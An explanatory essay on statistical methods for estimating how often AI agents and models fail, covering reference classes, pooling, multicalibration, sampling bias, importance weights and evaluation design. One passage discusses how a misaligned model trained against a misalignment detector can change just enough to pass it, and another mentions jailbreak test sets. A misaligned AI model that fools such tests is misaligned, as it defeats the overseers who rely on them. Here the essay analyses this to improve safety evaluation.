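Thorn gets his formula by constructing a narrower class. He pairs every member of the first class with every member of the second and keeps only the pairs in which both failed or both succeeded. A share rs of all pairs are double failures and a share (1 − r)(1 − s) are double successes, and the formula gives the proportion of the kept pairs that are double failures. The customer's run is in both original classes, so its pairing with itself is kept whether it fails or succeeds. If 60% of people in south-facing flats and 70% of people on the third floor own cars, the formula gives a 78% chance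 that someone in both groups owns one. This is outside Kyburg and Teng's range of 60% to 70%, but it seems right if each fact is a separate sign of owning a car. For Venn's consumptive English person, with rates of 10% and 90%, the formula gives 50%.

Thorn's formula treats 50% as neutral, so it counts any failure rate below 50% as evidence against failure. It therefore gives the customer's run a lower chance of failing (1.0%) than an average run (2%), which is hard to accept when databases make failure five times as common and Portuguese makes it four times as common. Pollock's rule instead treats the overall rate as neutral. Thorn objects that this produces extreme answers, because Pollock takes the overall rate among all objects, and hardly any objects are, say, gun owners. This objection is much weaker when the overall rate is for agent runs.

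Pollock's 32% is right if using a database and being in Portuguese are independent among failed runs and also among successful ones, but they may not be. If Portuguese runs fail more often only because more of them use a database, the right answer for the customer is 10%.

Sometimes the counts settle the question without any rule. Roth and Tolbert illustrate the reference-class problem with a rodeo at which only 10 of 1,000 people paid. Of the 10 Boy Scouts there, 9 paid, and of the 3 Canadians, 2 paid. The chance that Alfred, the only Canadian Scout, sneaked in seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is classed as an attendee, a Scout or a Canadian. But 9 Scouts and 2 Canadians make 11 payers unless someone belongs to both groups, and only 10 people paid, so Alfred must have paid.

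Reichenbach's advice to collect data on the overlap is practical for a company that can run its own tests. Venn's doctor could not send hundreds of consumptive English people to Madeira to see what happened, but the company can give its agent a few hundred database tasks in Portuguese.

### Pooling the narrow class with the wide one

Statisticians often avoid choosing between a wide class and a narrow one by combining them, a method called partial pooling. The company treats the 2% for all agent runs as if it were worth a certain number of earlier observations of payment runs, and then adds the real observations. If it gives the 2% the weight of 100 runs, it starts with 2 imaginary failures in 100. Adding 3 real failures in 20 gives 5/120, or 4.2%. With a weight of 10, it starts with 0.2 failures in 10 and ends with 3.2/30, or 10.7%. In general, for a wide-class rate P with weight m, and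 x failures in n runs of the narrow class, the estimate is

(mP + x) / (m + n).

The estimate is the narrow class's rate, 15%, if the wide class gets zero weight, and it approaches the wide class's 2% as that weight grows. Instead of choosing a class, we now choose a weight, which in Bayesian terms is the strength of the prior.

The weight reflects how much failure rates vary from one tool to another. If they follow a beta distribution (the usual choice for an unknown rate) with mean P and standard deviation s, the weight is P(1 − P)/s² − 1. A weight of 100 fits a company whose tools typically differ from the 2% average by about 1.4 percentage points, and a weight of 10 fits a difference of about 4.2 points. A company with records for thirty other tools can estimate that spread from its own data, but it still faces a reference-class problem, because it has to decide whether all thirty resemble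 the payment tool or only the few that can do something irreversible.

Some ways of answering it are clearly wrong. Thorn has suggested treating a narrow class as typical of all subsets of the wide class that are the same size. Wallmann illustrates this with an army company of 100, 25 of whom are non-commissioned officers. The company's command unit has ten members, of whom either two or three are non-commissioned officers. Among all possible groups of ten, two is slightly more common than three, and weighting the two possibilities by how common they are gives a member of the unit a 24.7% chance of being a non-commissioned officer. Wallmann argues that the distribution behind this method is inaccurate and proposes a different prior.

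The method in effect assumes that someone picked the unit's ten members at random, but armies presumably take rank into account. Payment runs aren't a random sample of agent runs either. If the company expected 5,000 payment runs and treated them as a random sample, the matching weight would be about 5,000, and 3 failures in 20 would raise the estimate only from 2% to 2.05%.

### Letting a statistical criterion choose

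The reference-class problem is a particular difficulty in litigation because each side can pick the class that suits it. Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, proposes solving it with model selection, a method from statistics. Each candidate class corresponds to a statistical model whose variables are the attributes that define the class. Litigants can then put forward competing models, and a court can compare how well they perform by a common standard.

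The standard Buchholz attributes to Cheng is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates, and L is the probability it gives to the observed data when those quantities take their best-fitting values. A lower AIC is better. The company could compare a model with one failure rate for all 1,000 runs to a model with two, one for payment runs and one for the rest. The first has an AIC of 198.1 and the second 192.5, so by this criterion the company should treat payment runs as a separate class and use their own failure rate of 15%.

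The next table shows what the company would estimate if fewer of the 20 payment runs had failed but the total number of failures had stayed at 20.

| Failed payment runs | Pooled, weight 100 | Pooled, weight 10 | Class chosen by AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 1.7% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 1 of 20 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2% |
| 2 of 20 | 3.3% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 3 of 20 | 4.2% | 10.7% | 15% |

The pooled estimates rise steadily, while the AIC's estimate jumps from 2% to 10% when a second run fails. Any method that selects one class and discards the other will have such a jump somewhere. A court may have to accept this jump because it needs a rule that neither side can adjust, and pooling requires someone to choose a weight, but the company doesn't need such a rule. The AIC also compares only the models that somebody has proposed, so it can't select a model that separates out payment runs if nobody thinks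 of one.

### Buchholz's case for deep networks

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks, the many-layered programs behind image recognition and language models, can overcome some instances of the reference-class problem. He notes that a class defined by many attributes corresponds to a statistical model with many variables, and that such models usually overfit, meaning they match accidents of their training data and predict new cases badly. Leaving out variables prevents overfitting but also discards attributes that matter. According to Buchholz, Cheng's method faces this dilemma whenever there are many relevant attributes and comparatively few cases.

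Large networks often avoid overfitting. In the classical picture, a model's error on new cases falls as the model becomes more flexible, then rises as it begins to overfit. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that the error can fall again once a network is flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly, often to below its earlier minimum. One explanation is that the usual training procedure tends to settle on solutions with small weights, so irrelevant inputs have little influence. Buchholz concludes that a network can start from an extremely narrow class (one defined by every pixel of an image, say) and keep only the attributes that help prediction, which is roughly what Salmon wanted.

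He limits the claim to predictions from large, detailed datasets. The claim also requires that training reaches the lowest possible error and that the network works reliably, and he notes that tiny changes to an input can fool some networks. Roth and Tolbert reject the claim outright. Researchers have repeatedly found that equally accurate networks disagree about many individual cases. If each network had found the right class for an individual, they should agree about that individual.

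Their objection seems right for probabilities, and Buchholz sets aside the version of the problem that involves estimating them. His main example is image classification, where the pixels are usually enough to tell what the picture shows, but what is recorded before an agent run starts is rarely enough to tell whether the run will fail. A network that predicts success for all of the company's runs is correct 98% of the time but doesn't identify which runs are risky.

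### Roth and Tolbert's use of disagreement

Roth and Tolbert's own approach starts with someone working "at scale," who wants a rule that assigns a probability to every case, not just one, such as a hospital program that estimates each patient's chance of readmission. They call such a rule a model, but "predictor" is clearer when the cases are runs of an AI model. If two predictors fit all the evidence equally well but disagreed about thousands of patients, the hospital's choice of who gets a nurse's visit would be arbitrary. Roth and Tolbert argue that a hospital with enough data never has to stay in this position.

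A predictor is ε-consistent with a class if its average forecast for the class is within ε of the actual rate. One predictor can be ε-consistent with many overlapping classes at once, a property called multicalibration. A problem arises if two predictors are both ε-consistent with every class anyone has checked, yet differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of all cases. The solution is to notice that the cases where they disagree form a class that nobody has checked.

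Suppose the company has outcomes for 10,000 agent runs, has two predictors of failure, A and B, and sets ε at 5 percentage points. The procedure, which Roth developed with Tolbert and Scott Weinstein, then works as follows.

1. Find the runs on which A and B differ by more than 5 points. Suppose there are 3,000.
2. Separate the runs on which A is higher (say 2,000) from those on which B is higher (1,000), and take the larger group. It always contains at least half of the disagreements, and so at least a share ε/2 of all runs.
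3. Compare the average forecasts in that group. Suppose A's is 12% and B's is 2%. Because the averages differ by more than ε, the actual rate can't be within ε/2 of both, so at least one predictor must be wrong about this group.
4. Count the actual failures. If 200 of the 2,000 runs failed, the rate is 10%, and B is 8 points too low.
5. Add 8 points to B's forecast for each of these runs.
6. Repeat with the corrected predictors until they differ by more than 5 points on no more than 5% of runs.

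Shifting every forecast in a group by the average error Δ lowers the mean squared error in that group by exactly Δ². Here that is 0.08², or 0.0064. The group makes up a fifth of all runs, so B's overall squared error falls by 0.00128. Each correction applies to at least a fraction ε/2 of runs and removes an average error of more than ε/2, so it lowers the overall squared error by more than ε³/8. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop.

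The theorem guarantees, at whatever confidence level the user chooses, that both predictors finish at least as accurate as they started and almost agree on almost all cases. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how many facts the predictors use about each case. For an initial squared error of at most 0.1, 95% confidence and an ε of 5 points, Roth and Tolbert give 800 rounds and 34,000 labelled cases, leaving out constant factors. With the ε³/8 bound, the worst case is 6,400 corrections to each predictor, which is still little work for a computer.

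An ε of 5 points is reasonable for hospital readmissions but far too coarse for an agent that fails 2% of the time. By that standard, a predictor that gives every run a 0% chance of failure agrees with one that gives every run 4%. Reducing ε to half a point, with a starting squared error of 0.02, raises the formula's result to about 48 million labelled runs. This is an upper bound, so fewer runs may be enough. Even so, scale helps much less with rare failures than the readmissions example suggests.

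The guarantee also covers only agreement between the two predictions, and both can be wrong. If both give every run a 2% chance of failure, they never disagree, and the procedure never examines the payment runs that fail 15% of the time. To catch that error, someone has to put payment runs on the list of classes to check. The list can be long, since the data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of classes, but rare classes require a lot of data. A patient who wants to know her own chance of readmission gets no guarantee. She may belong to the few per cent on whom the predictions still differ, or both may be wrong about her. Roth and Tolbert accept this, as "at scale" in their title implies, so the problem that Hájek left open for individuals remains.

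### When the outcomes come from tests

All of Roth and Tolbert's results assume that the labelled cases are independent draws from the population the predictors will be used on. A developer who has only test results before release can still carry out the procedure, but it will then guarantee accuracy and agreement only on tests.

The guarantee can fail in deployment even if the agent behaves the same way on each kind of task as it did in tests. Suppose the predictors disagree on 5% of test runs. If those runs are of a kind ten times as common in deployment as in tests (an importance weight of 10), the predictors will disagree on half of deployed runs. On kinds of task that never occur in the tests, nothing limits how often they disagree.

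If the agent behaves differently in deployment than in tests, the procedure can make a good predictor worse. Suppose the 2,000 disputed runs were tests, and similar runs in deployment fail only 3% of the time. B's original forecast of 2% was off by one percentage point. The procedure would change it to 10%, which is off by seven, and count the change as an improvement because it is more accurate on the tests. Pooling, the AIC and neural networks share this weakness, because each evaluates a class using data assumed to resemble future cases.

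Part of the procedure still works after release, though. Finding where two predictors disagree requires no outcomes, so the company can run both on its records of real use and have people check a random sample of the runs on which they disagree. This restores the assumption where it matters most, and people have to check only a fraction of the runs.

### Signs of a bad choice

Sometimes a class is suspicious because of how its members were chosen. Suppose there are 100 dachshunds, of which 30 die before the age of twelve, and someone forms a class from those 30 plus Flint. At most 1 in 31 members of this class lives to twelve. The class is also a subset of dachshunds that contains Flint, so applying the subset rule seems to imply that he will almost certainly die young. Thorn argues that anyone working out the rate has to treat Flint separately, because the other dogs were included for dying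 early, while he was included regardless of when he dies.

Companies can make the same mistake in a less obvious way. Suppose a company reports failures "in normal use" but decides whether a run counts as normal only after it has failed. Engineers investigate each failure, find something odd in the customer's instructions in half of them, and exclude those runs. Nobody checks the successful runs for odd instructions. The reported failure rate falls by about half, whether or not odd instructions make failure more likely.

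Even a sensibly defined class can also mislead if someone found it by searching through many classes. When the true failure rate is 2%, the chance of 3 or more failures in 20 runs is only 0.7%, so the result for payment runs looks like strong evidence that the tool matters. But if an analyst looked through 100 separate classes of 20 runs each, all with a true rate of 2%, the chance that at least one would show 3 or more failures is about 51%. The company should ask whether someone had singled out the payment tool before seeing the results. If not, it needs new payment runs to test the idea.

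When adding one attribute changes an estimate sharply, either the wide class or the narrow one is a poor guide. In Venn's example, adding "consumptive" to "man aged thirty" cuts the chance of surviving the year from 99% to 33%. If the second figure is based on many consumptives, the wide class was the poor guide. For the developer's ordinary requests, adding "with tools" nearly triples the misbehaviour rate, from 0.6% to 1.7%, but the higher rate comes from a single case of misbehaviour, so the narrow class is too small to support the change.

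You can tell these situations apart quickly by recomputing the pooled estimate with different weights. For the payment tool, weights of 100 and 10 give 4.2% and 10.7%, so the answer depends mostly on the company's assumptions about its tools. If the company ran 200 payment tasks and 30 failed, the same weights would give 10.7% and 14.4%, and with either weight the 2% failure rate for all runs would be much too low for this tool.

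## Finding out how the sample was selected and how far that can mislead

Thirty failures in 200 recorded payment runs would be good evidence of a high failure rate only if a run's outcome had no effect on whether it got into the records. If engineers kept logs mainly when a customer complained, the true rate could be far below the 15% in the records. An analyst therefore has to find out how each case entered the sample, and whether bad cases were more likely to enter than good ones.

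### How cases enter the usual samples

Most test questions are included because somebody thought of them or already had them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these, 43.3% included items their developers had written, and 42.6% included items reused from existing benchmarks. Only 17.1% included any items picked at random from a defined set of tasks, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get.

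The resulting bias can make a system look better or worse than it is. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark built from them will overstate how well a model handles larger numbers. People who write safety tests tend to concentrate on failures they already know about, so their tests probably overstate how often those failures happen in ordinary use and miss the ones nobody has thought of. Running such a test again won't reveal what it misses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out much of what it is supposed to measure.

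Developers also build tests from prompts that made earlier models fail, which raises the measured failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the model's outputs were unsafe on challenging harassment prompts, which OpenAI had built around its existing models' poor responses. On conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of turns would potentially violate its harassment policy. The first rate is more than 300 times the second.

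Prompts of this kind also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and the two sets of failures are unrelated. If a developer keeps only the 100 prompts that the old model failed, the old model will score 0% on them and the new one about 90%, although the two are equally good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test made of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Two older models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused less often than Astra. OpenAI says this is expected because the prompts were designed to break earlier models. Astra may well be better, but its lead on this test is probably larger than its lead on jailbreaks in general.

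When chats are donated, users select the sample. Volunteers probably hold back conversations about their health, their money or anything embarrassing, so a donated collection will understate whatever goes wrong in those conversations. Other people donate a chat because the model did something strange, which makes strange behavior look more common than it is. Asking for each volunteer's whole history avoids this second problem, but the sample still includes only people willing to hand over a history. The users in the public collection WildChat, for example, agreed to have their chats recorded in return for free use of a chatbot, so they knew that strangers might read them.

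A developer's own logs are closer to a full record, but they are usually incomplete. The developer may have no right to read some customers' conversations, and users delete others. People who got poor results from the model may have stopped using it, which makes the remaining traffic look better than what a new user would experience. Processing can also add errors. OpenAI strips identifying details from logged conversations before analysing them, and it suspects that this caused false positives when it looked for fabricated facts. It also analysed logs of its own staff using coding agents, and warns that those logs are better evidence of risk inside the company than of safety for outside customers.

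Incident databases involve the most steps of selection. A case gets in only if somebody noticed the harm, traced it to an AI system and reported it, and an editor accepted the report. Each step favours severe, obvious harms. The typical entry is therefore probably worse than the typical failure, and failures that are hard to notice, such as slightly wrong medical advice that a patient follows at home, are mostly missing. If the number of entries doubles in a year, the cause could be twice as many failures per use, twice as much use or twice as many journalists looking.

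Public collections of models and agents contain what their makers chose to publish. Abandoned models rarely appear, so these collections will usually look better than the full set of models people trained. They also leave out models that companies keep for their own use. And because many entries are small modifications of a few popular models, a thousand of them may contain much less information than a thousand separately trained models.

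### Meng's identity

It is possible to know the direction of a bias without knowing its size. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked on this problem after an agency asked him whether to trust a 5% survey sample or an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for the error of a sample average.

Take a population of N conversations, of which n are in the sample. For each conversation, let Y be 1 if the model misbehaved and 0 if it didn't, and let R be 1 if the conversation is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. Write "avg" for the average over all N conversations, so that avg(Y) is the true misbehaviour rate and avg(R) is n/N, the sampled fraction, or f for short. The product RY is 1 only for conversations that are both bad and in the sample. The rate in the sample is therefore avg(RY)/avg(R),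 and its error is

avg(RY)/avg(R) − avg(Y) = [avg(RY) − avg(R) × avg(Y)] / avg(R).

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of Y. In words, the error is the correlation between being selected and having the outcome, times a factor that depends on the fraction sampled, times how much the outcome varies.

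To check this on small numbers, suppose 40 of 1,000 conversations are bad and a sample of 100 contains 10 of the bad ones. The sample rate is 10%, which is 6 points above the true rate of 4%. ρ is 0.102, the square root of 900/100 is 3, and σ is 0.196, so their product is also 0.06.

Now suppose a company has one million conversations out of 100 million, and ρ is 0.005. The error is 0.005 × √99 × σ, or about 0.05σ. A random sample of m conversations has a typical error of σ/√m, which equals 0.05σ when m is about 400. The company's million conversations therefore give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 conversations chosen at random.

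Even a correlation as small as 0.005 can have this effect. If the true misbehaviour rate is 4%, that correlation arises when bad conversations are about a quarter more likely to enter the sample than good ones. The sample then shows a rate of about 5%. An analyst who treated the million conversations as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.04 percentage points, when the actual error is nearly one point.

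Meng found a correlation of this size in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005, meaning his supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have predicted his share of the vote no better than a random sample of about 400.

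For rare outcomes, even smaller correlations matter. Suppose the model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, so 100,000 of the 100 million are bad. A sample of a million that contains none of the bad conversations has a ρ of only −0.0032, and one that contains all of them has a ρ of 0.315. Meng gives general formulas for these limits and warns against judging the size of a correlation by intuition.

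### Why more data does not help

Random selection keeps ρ very small, though not exactly zero, typically around 1/√N. For 100 million conversations, that is 0.0001, and the company's 0.005 is fifty times as large. If the population grows and the company goes on sampling 1% of it with the same ρ, the error stays the same size while the margin of error computed from n shrinks, so the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong figure. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

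Sampling a larger fraction may help little, because ρ may rise as the sample grows. If ρ stayed at 0.005, ten million conversations out of 100 million would be worth about 4,400 random ones, and half the population would be worth 40,000. But if the company collects ten times as many conversations in the same way, bad ones will presumably still be a quarter more likely to enter. The sample will then still show 5%, ρ will have risen to about 0.017, and the ten million will still be worth only about 400 random ones.

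The company also can't calculate ρ from the sample, because R is 1 for every conversation in it. It needs outside information, as it would for any correction by weighting. Meng suggests learning from similar cases where the true result later became known, as it does after an election. A developer could similarly draw one small random sample, compare it with that year's donated chats and use the difference as a rough guide to next year's donations.

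The identity requires correctly recorded outcomes and applies only to samples taken from the population in question. It therefore can't be used for hand-written tests, or for this month's logs when the claim is about next month. The value of ρ depends on the question as well as the data, so donated chats might give an accurate estimate of how long conversations last but a poor one of how often suicide comes up.

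### Selection by passing a test

Developers' safety tests are a selection process, because customers use only models that passed. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models are bad, and a test catches 80% of bad models and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. On average, 2 bad models and 85.5 good ones pass, so about 2.3% of the models that pass are bad.

Now suppose the developer may retest a rejected model, up to some maximum number of attempts, and the results are independent. If the maximum is five, a bad model fails every attempt with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so it eventually passes 67% of the time.

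| Attempts allowed | Bad models passed | Good models passed | Bad share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 85.5 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 89.8 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 6.7 | 90.0 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 90.0 | 9.0% |

With enough attempts, the test has no effect and the bad share returns to 10%. A customer who knows only that a model passed can't tell which row applies.

If the developer instead discards each rejected model and trains an unrelated one, each new model faces the test once, and 2.3% of those that pass are bad, however many are discarded. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses this difference to argue that developers should test for misalignment at the end of training instead of training models to pass the test. In its example, 90% of training ideas produce a misaligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of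 misaligned ones, so half of the models that pass are aligned. But if the developer trains against the test, and training can easily change a misaligned model just enough to pass, the aligned share of the models that pass is probably still only 10%.

The post compares this to finding a French speaker by asking people to translate a phrase. Stopping strangers in the street works, but a poster offering £1,000,000 for the translation mostly attracts people who will look it up. Real developers fall somewhere in between, though, according to the post, because they use earlier test scores to decide what to try next.

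The 7% figure depends on a model's results being independent from one test to the next. If a model always gives the same answers to the same questions, retesting it gives the same result, and the bad share stays at 2.3%. Correlation keeps the bad share down in this case, but raises it for a developer who requires every model to pass five times. Only about 1 in 22,000 of the models that pass all five tests would be bad if results were independent, but the share would again be 2.3% if they were perfectly correlated, because the last four tests would add no information. The developer therefore needs to know whether a bad model that passes once is likely to pass again.

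The candidates can also be correlated, as a commenter on the post pointed out. Suppose instead of ten bad models in every hundred, there is a 10% chance that some shared flaw makes all 100 bad. The test would then reject about 80 models if the flaw is present and about 5 if it isn't. A developer who sees 80 rejections should not release any of the 20 models that passed, because they are almost certainly bad too.

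### Why the best score is too high

Choosing the model with the highest score is another form of selection. A score reflects both a model's quality and its luck with the questions, and the top scorer has usually had good luck. Suppose ten models would each answer 80% of a large pool of questions correctly, and each is tested on its own random set of 100. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, and the best of the ten will average about 86%. A developer who reports only the best score will overstate that model's accuracy by about 6 points on average, even if every score was measured correctly.

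*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The site allowed some companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. Part of that gain can be real, since the best of ten different versions may be a better model. But the researchers also submitted several private versions to the site and found that a company could gain an advantage even from identical versions, where the gain is entirely luck.

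The remedy is to score the winner again on new questions or with new votes. Luck on those played no part in its selection, so the new score has no upward bias.

### What passively collected data cannot validate

Meng's identity concerns a single population average. Developers often want to claim more, such as that a system works for every kind of user or knows about every kind of subject. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, NeurIPS 2024) examines whether tests can support such claims when the test data are by-products of what people do anyway.

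Imagine a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, in which every cell holds the rating that user would give that film. A company sees only the ratings people have posted and wants to know how accurately its software predicts the whole table. Nickel makes these assumptions:

- The number of ratings per user and per film follows a power law, so a few have very many and most have few.
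- Every cell counts equally towards the software's true error, whether or not anyone would ever watch that film.
- The full table has rank k or less, and every such table that fits the posted ratings is equally probable.

Rank measures how complicated people's tastes are. In a table of rank k, k numbers for each user and k for each film are enough to reproduce every rating. Working out a user's k numbers takes at least k ratings, just as solving for k unknowns takes k equations. Those ratings only help if the films have enough ratings of their own. The part of the table where this holds is called the k-core, and it is what remains after repeatedly deleting users and films with fewer than k ratings until every one left has at least k.

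Nickel proves that if any user or film lies outside the k-core, no test on the posted ratings can put a limit on the error over the whole table. This holds for any prediction software and any way of estimating its error, even one that reweights the data to correct for selection. For a power law matching Book Crossing, a dataset of book ratings, testing is valid for all users if tastes have rank 8, for 58.8% of users if they have rank 10, and for 0.2% if they have rank 100.

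Collecting more data in the same way is too slow to be practical, because new ratings go mostly to users and films that already have many. In one of Nickel's examples, with ten million users, it would take at least 2 × 10²¹ ratings on average to get one from a randomly chosen user. Writing a benchmark by hand to fill the gaps would require collecting data on more than 9.9 million of those users.

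To show what the theorem means in practice, Nickel constructed 100 tables of rank 50 that all matched the posted MovieLens film ratings almost perfectly. On ratings nobody had posted, two such tables typically differed by 23% to 49% of the full range, depending on the pair. The problem also affected some groups more than others. At rank 60, testing would be valid for 67% of the technicians in the data but only 14% of the homemakers.

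The argument also applies to language models if we replace ratings with facts. People write a lot about a few subjects and very little about most, so a test built from online text can't show that a model is accurate about everything.

Nickel notes that the theorem doesn't rule out valid conclusions about the distribution the data came from or about the densely observed part of the table. A developer interested in average use also doesn't need to weight every cell equally, because users ask about famous subjects more than obscure ones. The theorem matters most for claims about rare subjects and small groups of users.

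The assumption that all tables fitting the data are equally probable is also open to question. Nickel assumes so little because a test can't validate the assumptions it depends on. That is fair, but other evidence can sometimes support stronger assumptions. The theorem also appears to let unseen ratings take any value, whereas film ratings stop at five stars, which limits how wrong an estimate can be. The MovieLens experiment suggests that the uncertainty is still large.

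### Questions to ask of a sample

Medical researchers have standard forms for assessing the risk of bias in a clinical trial. *Towards a unified approach to formal "risk of bias" assessments* (Pescott, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) argues that journals and funders should require something similar for surveys and other descriptive research. It distinguishes coverage (whether the source of the data matches the target population), selection (whether the sample represents that source) and measurement (whether the recorded values are right). Readers can ask about all three when they assess a claim about a deployed AI system.

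- Which cases in the target population had no chance of entering? For a test written before release, the answer is all of them.
- Did whoever chose the cases know how they had turned out? A user who flags a wrong answer does, and so does an engineer who saves a failed run.
- How strong would the selection have to be to change the decision? Suppose a company finds misbehaviour in 1% of donated chats and would withdraw the product at 2%. If people are half as likely to donate a bad chat as a good one, the true rate is already about 2%.
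- How many models, versions or prompts did the developer try and not report?
- What happened to a model after it failed? The developer may have discarded it, retested it unchanged, or trained it until it passed.
- Who or what judged the outcomes, and which mistakes would the judge make? GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on avoiding hateful content, against 0.943 for its predecessor. When OpenAI investigated, it found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.
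- Has anyone checked the result against a random sample, even one of a few hundred cases?

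## Correcting a non-random sample by weights, models and bounds

An analyst who can't draw a random sample of deployment may still be able to adjust the sample she has so that it resembles deployment. Suppose a developer's test suite is 80% adversarial prompts (written to provoke a failure), 15% coding requests and 5% ordinary chat. The analyst expects a very different mix in deployment. For now, we can treat the measured failure rate on each kind of prompt as the model's true rate.

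| Kind of prompt | Share of test suite | Share of deployment | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80% | 1% | 5% |
| Coding | 15% | 30% | 1% |
| Ordinary chat | 5% | 69% | 0.1% |

The failure rate over the whole suite is 0.8 × 5% + 0.15 × 1% + 0.05 × 0.1%, or 4.16%. Replacing the suite's shares with the deployment shares gives 0.01 × 5% + 0.30 × 1% + 0.69 × 0.1%, or 0.42%, about a tenth of the raw rate. Coding failures account for most of the corrected rate but less than 4% of the raw rate.

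### What the correction assumes

The 0.42% is right only if every kind of case in deployment also appears in the suite (overlap) and no unmeasured cause affects both which cases entered the suite and whether the model fails on them.

The developer can check overlap, at least for recorded features. She can list the kinds of conversation in an earlier model's traffic and look for each in the suite. If 5% of the traffic is voice calls and the suite has none, she has no failure rate for them to put in the sum.

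Unmeasured causes are harder to correct for. Suppose the model fails on 5.5% of coding requests when it has tools and on 0.5% when it doesn't. Tools take time to set up, so testers included them in only a tenth of the coding prompts, which gives the 1% failure rate in the table. If customers use tools in 60% of their coding requests, the failure rate for coding in deployment is 3.5% and the overall rate is 1.17%, nearly three times the corrected figure. A developer who recorded tool use could have split the coding group in two, but without that record her data won't reveal the mistake.

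No statistical test on the sample can rule out such causes. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) cites a proof that any model in which selection depends on the missing outcomes has a counterpart that fits the observed data equally well but in which selection doesn't depend on them. Pescott and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the risk of bias even after adjusting for it.

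Doubt is particularly warranted with language models, because prompts of the same kind can produce very different results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared harmful queries with 25 rewordings and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The 5% for adversarial prompts may therefore depend heavily on who wrote them. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people, and found that most of the new styles lowered scores even though the content was the same.

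Reweighting prompts also can't help if the model treats the same prompt differently in a test than in deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that inconsistencies in how the test environment reproduced the real one contributed more to its forecast errors than changes in the mix of inputs did.

### Weights and effective sample size

The developer can get the same 0.42% by giving each prompt an importance weight. Dividing deployment shares by suite shares gives weights of 0.01/0.80 = 0.0125 for an adversarial prompt, 0.30/0.15 = 2 for a coding request and 0.69/0.05 = 13.8 for a chat. She then divides the total weight of the failures by the total weight of all prompts.

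The correction costs precision, because most of the weight now rests on a few prompts. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw².

If the suite has 1,000 prompts, the weights add up to 800 × 0.0125 + 150 × 2 + 50 × 13.8 = 1,000, and their squares add up to about 10,122. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/10,122 ≈ 99, so the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 99 conversations drawn at random from deployment.

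The formula is a rule of thumb that treats outcomes as equally variable in every group. Failures are rare in chat, where the weights are largest, so the estimate here is actually about as precise as one from 270 random conversations. That precision is still poor, because the standard error is 0.39 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate.

The developer doesn't know the true rates and has to estimate them from her sample. About 95% of the time, none of her 50 chats would fail, and if the other groups matched the table, her estimate would be 0.35%. If one chat did fail, the observed rate for chat would be 2% and her estimate would be 1.73%, so a single prompt out of 1,000 would make the estimate about five times as high.

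Analysts often respond by capping the largest weights. With a cap of 5, the effective sample size rises to about 170, but the estimate moves to 0.67%, because chat now counts for less than its share of deployment. If the developer can still write prompts, she'd do better to change the suite to match the proportions in deployment. With 1,000 prompts in those proportions, the standard error would be about 0.20 percentage points and no weights would be needed.

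### Known and assumed chances of selection

Survey statisticians also use weights when they have drawn the sample themselves. If πᵢ is case i's chance of selection, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each outcome yᵢ by that chance:

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where N is the size of the population and the sum runs over the sampled cases. Suppose a company had a million conversations last month and its reviewers pick at random 800 of the 10,000 adversarial ones, 150 of the 300,000 coding ones and 50 of the 690,000 chats. An adversarial conversation had an 8% chance of selection, so it stands for 12.5 conversations, while a chat stands for 13,800. These are the developer's weights multiplied by 1,000. Kawano and colleagues report that Pinterest monitors its traffic for policy-violating content with an estimator of this kind.

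The company uses the same arithmetic as the developer, but its estimate is much better supported. Its reviewers picked conversations at random within each kind, so tool use and every other unrecorded feature will balance out on average. The developer's prompts are not a random sample from deployment. Her weights correct the shares of the three kinds, but she has to assume that everything else matches.

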